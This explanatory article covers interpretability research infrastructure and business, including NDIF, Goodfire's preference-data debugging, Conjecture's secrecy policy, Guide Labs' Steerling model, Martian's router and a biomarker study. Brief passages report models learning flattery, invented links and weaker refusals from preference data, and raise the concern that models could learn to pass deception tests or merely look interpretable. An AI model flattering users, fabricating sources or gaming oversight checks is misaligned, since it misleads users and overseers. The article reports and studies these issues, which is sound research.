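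2. NNsight turns the graph into text and sends it to NDIF, which forwards it to the processors that hold the model. NDIF splits the largest models across several processors, each of which receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters.
3. The server starts running the prompt through the model. When it gets to the chosen component, it writes 10 into the three positions and carries on from the altered numbers.
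4. The researcher's computer downloads whatever the code marked with "save", which here is the model's output.

Without "remote=True", the same code runs on the researcher's own machine, so a student can develop an experiment on a small model and then run it on a large one remotely.

Returning only the saved values makes a big difference to speed. Llama 3.1 405B computes 16,384 activations in each of its 126 layers for every token. A thousand-token text therefore produces about 4 gigabytes of activations, which would take more than a minute to download at 60 megabytes a second. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher for editing and then back. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the two systems were about equally fast at running a model, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment edited the model's activations.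 NDIF was also faster than loading a model onto one's own cluster for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, because a graph contains only operations that the server can keep separate from other users' work. Users work with copies of the parameters and cannot alter the originals. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model. An NDIF experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, since layer 10 has already run.

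### Free access and paid access

| | Ordinary commercial API | Ember at its launch | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Usually per token | $0.35 or $1.90 per million tokens | Free |
| Who can use it | Paying customers | Paying customers | Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator |
| Models | Closed and open-weight models, including the most capable | Two Llama models | Open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters |
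| What users can change | The prompt and a few settings | The strength of labelled features | Activations in any layer, and the calculations done with them |
| Repeating an experiment later | Only while the company offers the same model | Only while Goodfire runs the service, though the autoencoders are free to download | On NDIF or any large enough computer, with the same code and parameters |
| Help for users | Documentation and customer support | Feature search and Auto Steer | Tutorials, Workbench and a small team |

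Price is probably the least important of these differences. An experiment with ten million tokens on Ember's larger model would have cost $19, which most research groups could afford. The freedom to intervene matters more. A researcher needs raw activations to compare sparse autoencoders with difference-in-means, as AxBench did, and NDIF provides them.

Ember was easier to use because Goodfire had already found and labelled the features, whereas NDIF's users have to train or download their own autoencoders and write code to apply them. NDIF's team page lists only four staff besides the five professors in charge. A business couldn't build a product on NDIF's free service, which is for research and education.

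NDIF has a clear advantage in reproducibility. A researcher can publish the intervention graph, and others can run exactly the same experiment years later as long as somebody keeps the model's parameters. This makes it easy to check whether a result was computed correctly, though not whether the researcher interpreted it correctly.

### The two communities that study language models

University research on the internal workings of language models is older than the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how this research came to have a rival. Researchers in natural language processing were already analysing neural networks in 2016, using probes, neuron studies and deliberate changes to activations. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences.

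Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from heat maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. In computer vision, the methods did differ. When Olah's colleagues and followers moved to language models in 2021, they mostly didn't engage with the existing field, which already had similar goals and tools.

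By then the difference was largely cultural. Many of the newcomers came from outside natural language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. University researchers, who depend on reviewed papers, often didn't know this work existed. When they found it, they complained that it reinvented their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

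Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic" now has four meanings. The strictest covers only research that establishes which internal steps cause an output, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are social, covering either work by members of the newer community or all interpretability research. They explain the last meaning by incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and it was the topic that most excited prospective doctoral students. Established researchers therefore had good reason to apply the name to their existing work.

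Public funding also rewards papers. NDIF asks its users to cite the NNsight paper and to email it whenever they publish, so that it can track its impact. This pushes researchers towards results they can write up and others can check. Small open-weight models suit such work because a student can run many experiments on them during a degree.

The two communities have since grown closer, at least through personal ties. Sarah Wiegreffe joined NDIF's advisory board. Naomi Saphra commented on a draft of a 2026 Goodfire paper co-written by Atticus Geiger, who led one of the overlooked 2020 studies of activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that some of the generous funding could disappear if people worried about AI risk lost faith in mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year later suggests the worry was reasonable. If private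 donors leave, academic groups will depend more on programmes like NDIF.

### How Goodfire used Ai2's open training data

The Goodfire paper that Saphra commented on relies heavily on open research from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that develops the Olmo language models. Ai2 releases the models' training data, training recipes, intermediate versions and tests, along with the finished parameters. This let Goodfire study how a particular set of training examples changes a model, which outsiders can't do with a closed model or with most open-weight ones.

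The study concerns preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs. In theory, this training changes the probability of an answer from π₀ to

π ∝ π₀ × exp(*r*/β)

where *r* is the reward implied by the preferences and β limits how far the model moves. Suppose that β is 1 and that the chosen answers tend to be helpful and also to contain links, with each quality adding 1 to the reward. Compared with an answer that has neither quality, a helpful answer with links becomes *e*² ≈ 7.4 times more likely than before. A useless answer with links still becomes 2.7 times more likely, so the model has also learned to add links for their own sake.

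Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such unintended lessons before training. They passed the preference pairs through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active in each answer. They then grouped related features, grouped similar pairs, and measured which features the preferences favoured in each group of pairs compared with the rest of the data. For example, if refusal features appear in 10% of the chosen answers and 60% of the rejected ones for requests that present a crime as fiction, with no such gap elsewhere, the method predicts that training will make the model refuse these requests less often.

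The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how strongly different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). Narrower predictions, tied to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Both figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire trained on Dolci, rather than from Olmo. Goodfire measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, so the 90% doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on prompts unlike the training data.

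The method traced a loss of safety to individual pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* quotes one prompt, set in a fictional world without ethics, in which a rogue AI has to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire tried several remedies, including removing the 5% of pairs that best matched the unwanted behaviour. It also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but replaces the reward *r* with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the correction.

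| Model and training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before preference training | 12.0% | 89.6% | 54.1% |
| After ordinary preference training | 13.2% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| With 5% of pairs removed | 5.8% | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| With reward shaping | 1.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B before preference training | 9.0% | 90.0% | 58.8% |
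| After ordinary preference training | 14.3% | 100.0% | 69.8% |
| With 5% of pairs removed | 5.1% | 97.6% | 68.8% |
| With reward shaping | 3.4% | 96.4% | 68.9% |

Removing pairs cut harmful responses by more than half in both models and lowered accuracy by at most one point. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses even more, but the smaller model then refused almost a fifth of harmless requests, about twice as many as before preference training. Goodfire doesn't mention this in its post for prospective customers. These results come from the best settings Goodfire found for each method, so another team should expect somewhat smaller gains.

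Goodfire had much less success with the other problems it found, which it studied in Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary preference training raised the number of invented web links in answers to 100 sensitive questions from 37 to 412. Reward shaping lowered it only to 399, while using a plain text search to remove pairs with links in the chosen answer lowered it to 354 without any interpretability. Training also raised the flattery score for answers to nonsensical physics questions from 1.32 to 2.18, and the best correction lowered it to 1.80. Goodfire also found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training increased the model's tendency to write such stories, and filtering barely reduced it.

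The study is therefore better evidence for finding problems than for fixing them, and independent research on Olmo 3 7B is consistent with this. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found that safety-related values grow stronger in the stage before preference training, then weaken during it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested variants of Goodfire's methods on the earlier stage, removing the examples they ranked as most responsible for a behaviour and retraining the model. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding examples. The main exception was refusal, which was also Goodfire's clearest success.

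### What Goodfire took and what it gave back

Goodfire relied heavily on open research for this study, using Ai2's data, models and tests, two academic benchmarks of harmful requests, and a test of steering modelled on AxBench. Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, also depended on Ai2's intermediate models. Comparing them showed that preference training had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to answer harmful requests that came with formatting instructions. Leon Bergen, a lead author of the 2026 paper who works at both Goodfire and the University of California, San Diego, told Ai2 that because the pipeline was open, the team "didn't have to guess" which part of it had caused an effect.

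In return, Goodfire published the method and its failures, and released a viewer that lets anyone browse the problem clusters in Dolci. Ai2 learned about faults in its dataset and got a good advertisement for open models. Goodfire built the method into Silico, which it sells.

This seems a fair exchange, although Goodfire gets the commercial gain. Ai2 releases its work so that others will use it, and Goodfire's use of it doesn't leave less for universities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a doctoral student and a co-author who used the same resources to trace a model's social reasoning back to its training documents. The exchange would be less fair if companies stopped publishing what they learn from open models, since Ai2 and the universities would still bear the cost.

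### Where academic research falls short

Shared processors have narrowed the gap in computing power but not closed it. A 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, still attributes the focus on small models to limited computing power. The two largest models NDIF offered in June 2026 were well over a year old. In late 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited testers for a service that would let users load other models on demand. It aimed to eventually cover any model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

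None of this gives academics access to the internals of Claude or GPT models. A company could install NDIF's software on its own servers and let outsiders run experiments without handing over the parameters. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* calls this structured access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues urged companies to do this in 2024, but the companies have commercial and security reasons to refuse.

Peer review is slow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024 and presented the reviewed version at a conference in April 2025, by which time Goodfire had launched Ember. But review can catch errors that are missed when work is rushed. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model.

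Replication is also uneven, and rerunning someone's code solves only part of the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can behave alike without reproducing the same features. If so, two careful groups could study the same model and find different concepts. Feature labels are uncertain too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that scores for automatically written feature descriptions vary mainly with how the process is set up. Companies face the same difficulty. Goodfire, for example, used GPT-5-mini to describe the clusters in Dolci, then checked the descriptions by reading examples.

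## Conjecture, Guide Labs and Martian

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It was an early for-profit company in the field, starting more than two years before Goodfire. Conjecture kept risky results secret unless there was a good case for releasing them, whereas university groups have to publish to survive. It no longer focuses on interpretability. Guide Labs and Martian have since tried other ways of earning money from the subject. Guide Labs trains language models meant to be readable from the start, and Martian sells predictions of which model will answer a question best.

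### Conjecture's rules on secrecy

Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online community that built and released open language models. Conjecture (2022) argued that a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly and still leave its researchers free. The company raised about $10 million in 2022, and its founders kept complete control. Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

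Conjecture had investors before it had a product. It said in a footnote to its founding announcement on LessWrong, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, that it might sell access to useful models, interpretability tools or services, or "something else entirely". Its research plans included training one language model to label the neurons of another.

Conjecture published its secrecy rules in July 2022 as the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. Conjecture was worried about infohazards that would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Obvious examples were code, techniques or theories that make networks train faster. The policy also covered Conjecture's interest in techniques that others had already published, since revealing that interest could draw attention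 to them.

Conjecture justified the strictness of its policy with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The policy therefore limited what employees could tell one another as well as outsiders.

| Level | Who could know | What it took to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the infohazard coordinator |
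| Private | Named groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumed it could never take the information back |

At the start of each project, its leader and the infohazard coordinator, Leahy, chose a level. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" had to start as secret. People on a secret project could tell colleagues that they were working on one, but nothing more, and they were supposed to discuss it aloud rather than in writing. Conjecture would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, but it promised leniency for honest mistakes.

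These rules made it much easier to keep a project secret than to make it public. When Conjecture published them, it was still recruiting the trusted outsiders who would have to approve a release. The rules also left Leahy as the only person sure to know about every project, so employees would have found it hard to judge whether the company as a whole was speeding up AI. This was even harder for outsiders, who could not easily tell a company withholding dangerous results from one that was protecting trade secrets or had found nothing.

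### Why Conjecture's work changed

Conjecture admitted in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Its main interpretability paper had proposed using polytopes instead of neurons as the basic unit of analysis. Polytopes are regions of a network's activations within which the network behaves like a linear function. In the retrospective, the company judged their practical use "negligible" because the idea gave researchers nothing new to do.

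Conjecture's other problem was money. It had spent months making its research "legible" to charitable funders, which slowed the work, and decided that these funders could not pay for its plans anyway. It wished it had built products earlier and concentrated on venture capital. It set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, and promised that this would not take resources away from research.

The retrospective also reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar secrecy policy and only one had adopted such a policy privately. Conjecture kept its own policy but decided to publish everything else faster, including work that was "imperfect, sometimes even stupid". It had already released *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions with researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere. Its early work on sparse autoencoders, led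 by Lee Sharkey, also became public.

Interpretability was still part of the company's plans at that point, but Conjecture soon moved to what it calls cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps, and many of its interpretability researchers left. In 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription app unrelated to interpretability. By June 2026 Conjecture's *Our Story* described a company with its own language models and business customers, although the newest article on the page dated from December 2024. Leahy stepped down as chief executive in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence.

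Conjecture's investors had backed the company rather than a line of research, so it was free to drop interpretability when the research disappointed. Any venture-backed interpretability company could do the same, though a university group may also have to change subject if its grant runs out.

### The debate over publishing

Conjecture's worry was common among safety researchers at the time. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, set out both sides and collected other researchers' opinions. Its main example of harm concerned induction heads, components of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model follow a later "Ada" with "Lovelace". Anthropic's researchers had described induction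 heads, and two papers on improving AI models then cited that work as a core motivation. In a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that one such paper, on a design called H3, had alarmed safety researchers on Twitter and helped prompt the 2023 post.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could speed up AI. It could directly reveal how to build a better model, inspire someone else's design, or shorten the cycle of trial and error by showing developers what a model has learned. They knew of no case of the first, but suspected this was because interpretability was still too weak to be useful for anything, including safety.

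A contributor who signed as Lucius took this argument furthest, saying that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build far more powerful models. A commenter on the post compared this with quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. If this is right, any interpretability result good enough to matter for safety will also help to build stronger AI, so safety researchers would wait in vain for results that help only them.

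The case for publishing is that alignment is difficult and probably needs many people to build on one another's work. Newcomers can't contribute to documents that only insiders see, academics need publications, and authors who expect public criticism check their results more carefully. One commenter added that far more people work on making AI more capable than on interpretability, so publishing helps interpretability proportionally more.

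Another comment quoted the writer 1a3orn, who argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy when they imagine progress coming from a single great insight. Tools such as cars and programming libraries improved through thousands of small changes by their users. 1a3orn would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if, in return, everyone could easily look inside their models. This is a good argument for releasing software, but a weaker one for publishing a new theory of how networks learn, which a few people could develop in private.

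Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers could publish low-risk work widely, such as a description of one more circuit or a new probe, and show a discovery with more potential for misuse to a few trusted people first. Neel Nanda, who now helps lead interpretability at Google DeepMind, opposed secrecy and thought what researchers chose to study mattered more than whether they published it. Nanda hoped the field would not give the highest status to making models better. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders.

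In the same debate, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, wrote that people who work on risky research should be "divested from potential windfalls". Investors in an interpretability company, and staff with shares in it, cannot meet that standard. In the comments, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the rest of the company build stronger models. One suspected subtle pressure to do what colleagues found exciting, and another thought that the team had almost complete freedom, but neither had direct evidence.

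### Openness since 2023

The early alarm looks overstated. Chan replied that, as far as Chan knew, no advance credited to interpretability had been used in the best models or had kept working as models grew. Chan did not think this settled the matter, because one exception could have a very large effect.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, interprets the evidence differently. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, he argues that studies of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, have led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Potts counts informal analysis that many interpretability researchers would not consider part of their field. The difference in attitude is more striking, since researchers in 2023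 feared that interpretability would improve models, while Potts wants the field to look for methods that do so.

Open publication was the norm in 2025 and 2026. Sharkey and colleagues from competing organisations published their *Open Problems* review in a journal in September 2025. Researchers now complain more often that published results are hard to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much to compare directly. Lan and colleagues call for researchers to review one another's experiments continuously.

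Companies still withhold a good deal, including the internals of closed models and Goodfire's platform, but mostly for commercial or security reasons rather than from fear of advancing AI. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan warned that if researchers published good tests for deception, companies might train their models to pass them, and advised keeping some tests "in reserve". This concern is more pressing now that companies such as Goodfire use interpretability in training.

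### Guide Labs and models built to be readable

Casper also observed in 2023 that making a model more interpretable usually makes it less capable. Guide Labs is betting that this loss of capability can stay small. Its chief executive and co-founder, Julius Adebayo, argues that people should design models to be understandable instead of reverse-engineering them afterwards. He first made this case in *Interpretable Intelligence* in December 2024. The start-up programme Y Combinator has backed the company, which raised $9 million in seed funding, according to *Guide Labs vs Stability AI*, a page by the software vendor Respan.

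On February 23, 2026, Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls it the first language model that can trace any word it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. Anyone can download the model and the code for working with it. A technical report followed in the summer.

To train such a model, Guide Labs first needed text labelled with concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlas, the company's system for producing those labels. Atlas attached hundreds of millions of free-form tags to passages from millions of documents, then merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" and "Mediterranean cuisine". A model trained on the results labelled more than a trillion tokens of text.

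Steerling learns to fill in hidden words, like other diffusion language models, and also learns to recognise the labelled concepts. Most of it is an ordinary network. Just before the output, however, an extra module rebuilds the final activations *h* as a sum of three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* comes from the 33,000 known concepts and *u* from about 100,000 more that the model discovers during training, while *ε*, the residual, is whatever remains. Because each word's score is a weighted sum of these activations, it splits exactly into the same parts. Suppose that a toy version is completing "She fried the onions in …":

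| Part of the score | "olive" | "butter" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "Mediterranean cuisine" | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.8 |

If these are the only two options, the model picks "olive" 77% of the time. Switching off "Mediterranean cuisine" lowers the scores to 1.0 and 1.6, and "olive" drops to 35%. A sparse autoencoder usually loses some of the activations in its reconstruction, but this sum loses nothing because it includes the residual.

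But the breakdown explains only the last step. It shows that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive". The many layers that activated the concept are as opaque as those of any other model. Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each word comes through concepts, but that figure includes discovered concepts, which somebody still has to name and check.

The other two kinds of tracing also have limits. The software tests which words in a prompt mattered by replacing them with a blank that the model has learned to interpret as missing information. This is cleaner than deleting words from the prompt of an ordinary model, which may never have seen such gaps in training. In its February announcement, Guide Labs promised to show what training data "drove the output". Its June summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes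 finding the data that the output most resembles. This is a weaker claim, because a similar document need not have caused the answer.

### What readability costs and what it buys

The best evidence on how the concept module affects performance comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained two types of language model, each with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with concepts were slightly worse at predicting text, but the gap did not widen as the models grew. The module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be under 1% of a frontier model's. Steerling is far smaller than the models frontier labs sell, so the claim that the gap would stay small at their scale is still a projection.

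Guide Labs also compares Steerling with other open models on seven standard tests:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.3 |
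| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average, and ahead of those with comparable compute budgets. The first claim is roughly right, since the other six average 57.8, though OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead. LLaDA, another diffusion model, is an exception to the second claim. It used about as much compute as LLaMA2 and beat Steerling by 10 points. The models differ in their data as well as their design, so the table can't show how much of any gap is due to the concept module.

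Guide Labs presents control as the main benefit. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company identifies the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppresses them without retraining the model.

An outside test was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards. The researchers then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard. On the cases written by physicians, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the choice of concepts made no detectable difference.

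This is a serious result for a model whose selling point is control, but it comes from a single task that was hard for Steerling. Guide Labs had released it as a base model, without training it to follow instructions. Its concepts may also represent medical danger poorly. Basu and colleagues describe them as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, scientific writing and code. The other model in the study, Qwen 2.5 7B, has no concept module and fared only somewhat better. A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the best steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

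A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that Guide Labs trains the model on the same concept labels that people later use to inspect it, so the model might learn to look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because each concept's contribution is part of the arithmetic that produces the score, but it cannot guarantee that a concept labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" represents only that.

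Guide Labs is unusually open. It has released its model, its code and a map of the concepts in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. It is much less clear who pays for its work.

### Martian and the business of prediction

Martian makes money from interpretability less directly. Two University of Pennsylvania graduates, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, founded the company, which had five people in late 2023, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. In March 2023 it released its first model router, a service that passes each customer's question to whichever language model is likely to handle it best. In November 2023 it raised $9 million from NEA, Prosus Ventures and others. In an announcement carried by AIwire as *Martian Raises $9M for Advanced Model Mapping to Enhance LLM Performance* (2023), the company called its technology "the first commercial application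 of mechanistic interpretability".

A router has to predict how well each model will answer without running them all, since running them would cost more than it saved. It can then choose the model with the highest value of

(chance of a good answer × value of a good answer) − price

LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI services, found in October 2026 that Martian charged $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and $3 and $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 therefore costs 0.6 cents with GPT-4.1 and 1.05 cents with Claude. If a good answer is worth 10 cents to the customer, and the router predicts a 90% chance of success for GPT-4.1 and 92% for Claude, GPT-4.1 is the better choice, with an expected gain after the price of 8.4 cents against 8.15. On a harder question, where the chances are 60% and 85%,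 Claude is better, with 7.45 cents against 5.4. Martian is really selling these predictions, because the customer gains only if they are accurate.

Martian calls its method model mapping, which SiliconANGLE's *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology for apps* (2023) describes as turning opaque models into a more interpretable form. Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, a summary of the company's launch post, reports that the router could beat GPT-4 on 91.8% of the tasks in a set of OpenAI tests, at lower cost. A router can do this without any interpretability, because different models are good at different things. Martian also has no access to the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude, so it presumably has to predict their behaviour largely from their past answers. Amazon and others sell routers too. Martian's interpretability research adds value to its router only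 if it makes these predictions better than those of an ordinary classifier trained on such answers, which the published accuracy figure doesn't test.

Martian's business model does have an advantage over Goodfire's expensive research projects, because every routed question can bring in a little money without taking up an engineer's time. Martian says it avoids consulting in favour of "products that scale with global LLM usage" because studying the best models takes enormous computing power. Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, reported that developers at more than 300 companies were using Martian's products, though this doesn't show how many paid.

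In December 2025 Martian also described a $1 million prize for outside researchers working on interpretability, with a focus on models that write code. *Martian Interpretability Challenge* lists four faults in current research: it finds correlations more often than causes, engineers can't use it, its successes don't generalise, and its methods don't scale to the largest models. Code suits the prize because a program either passes its tests or fails them, so researchers can check whether an explanation of the model's behaviour predicts the result. Martian does not appear to have announced any winners.

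A prize lets a small company draw on the work of many groups and pay only for success, but entrants have to cover their own costs until then. Martian also does its own research. In December 2025 it announced that it had hired Fazl Barez, one of Lan's co-authors on auditable interpretability, according to Plushcap's list of the company's posts. The following month it released ARES, free software for training coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Conjecture's 2022 rules would probably have kept a project like that secret at first.

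## Reading scientific models for paying partners

Goodfire also sells its methods to organisations that train AI models on scientific data. Such a model may predict which patients have a disease or which mutations are harmful, but its predictions come without explanations. If researchers can find out what the predictions are based on, they may learn something new about biology. Most of Goodfire's known scientific partners work in biology and medicine, though in July 2025 it also announced a partnership with Radical AI in materials science.

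### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Goodfire traces the idea to AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts that human players lack. Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They discarded concepts that human games already contained and those that did not help another AI system play after learning them. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side, while AlphaZero moved its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four grandmasters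 found more of its moves in new puzzles.

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because answers are much easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Goodfire has since applied the approach in those fields.

### An Alzheimer's signal in the length of DNA fragments

The company Prima Mente trains AI models on biological data, tests their predictions in its own laboratory and runs clinical trials. It also hopes to design drugs, according to the trade publication GEN. Its model Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the human epigenome, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a common chemical mark. Some of the DNA came from cells, and some came from short fragments that dying cells release into the blood.

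In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025), Prima Mente reported that Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. For Alzheimer's, the company took blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The two groups were similar in age and sex. A classifier combined Pleiades' activations for the DNA fragments in each sample, first by region of the genome and then for each person.

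But Prima Mente didn't know which signals the classifier was using. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company had thousands of possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) and needed to decide which ones deserved laboratory time. Goodfire's researchers joined its team to find out. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes what they did:

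1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes could accurately read a fragment's length and its methyl marks, but were worse at telling where in the genome it came from. This showed what information was available, though not what the classifier used.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
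3. They plotted the activations in three dimensions. The fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length, and the curve's shape was distinctive at certain lengths, including 147 and 167 letters. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools. The shorter length is the DNA wrapped around one spool, and the longer one also includes the stretch that links it to the next.
4. They built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades at all. It started from seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates. The researchers resampled their data 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples.

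The result surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methyl marks and not to fragment length.

The researchers then tested the simple classifier on 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing would give about 0.5. If 12 of the 25 were patients, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier gave the patient the higher score in about 122 of them.

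| Measures the simple classifier used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methyl marks | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

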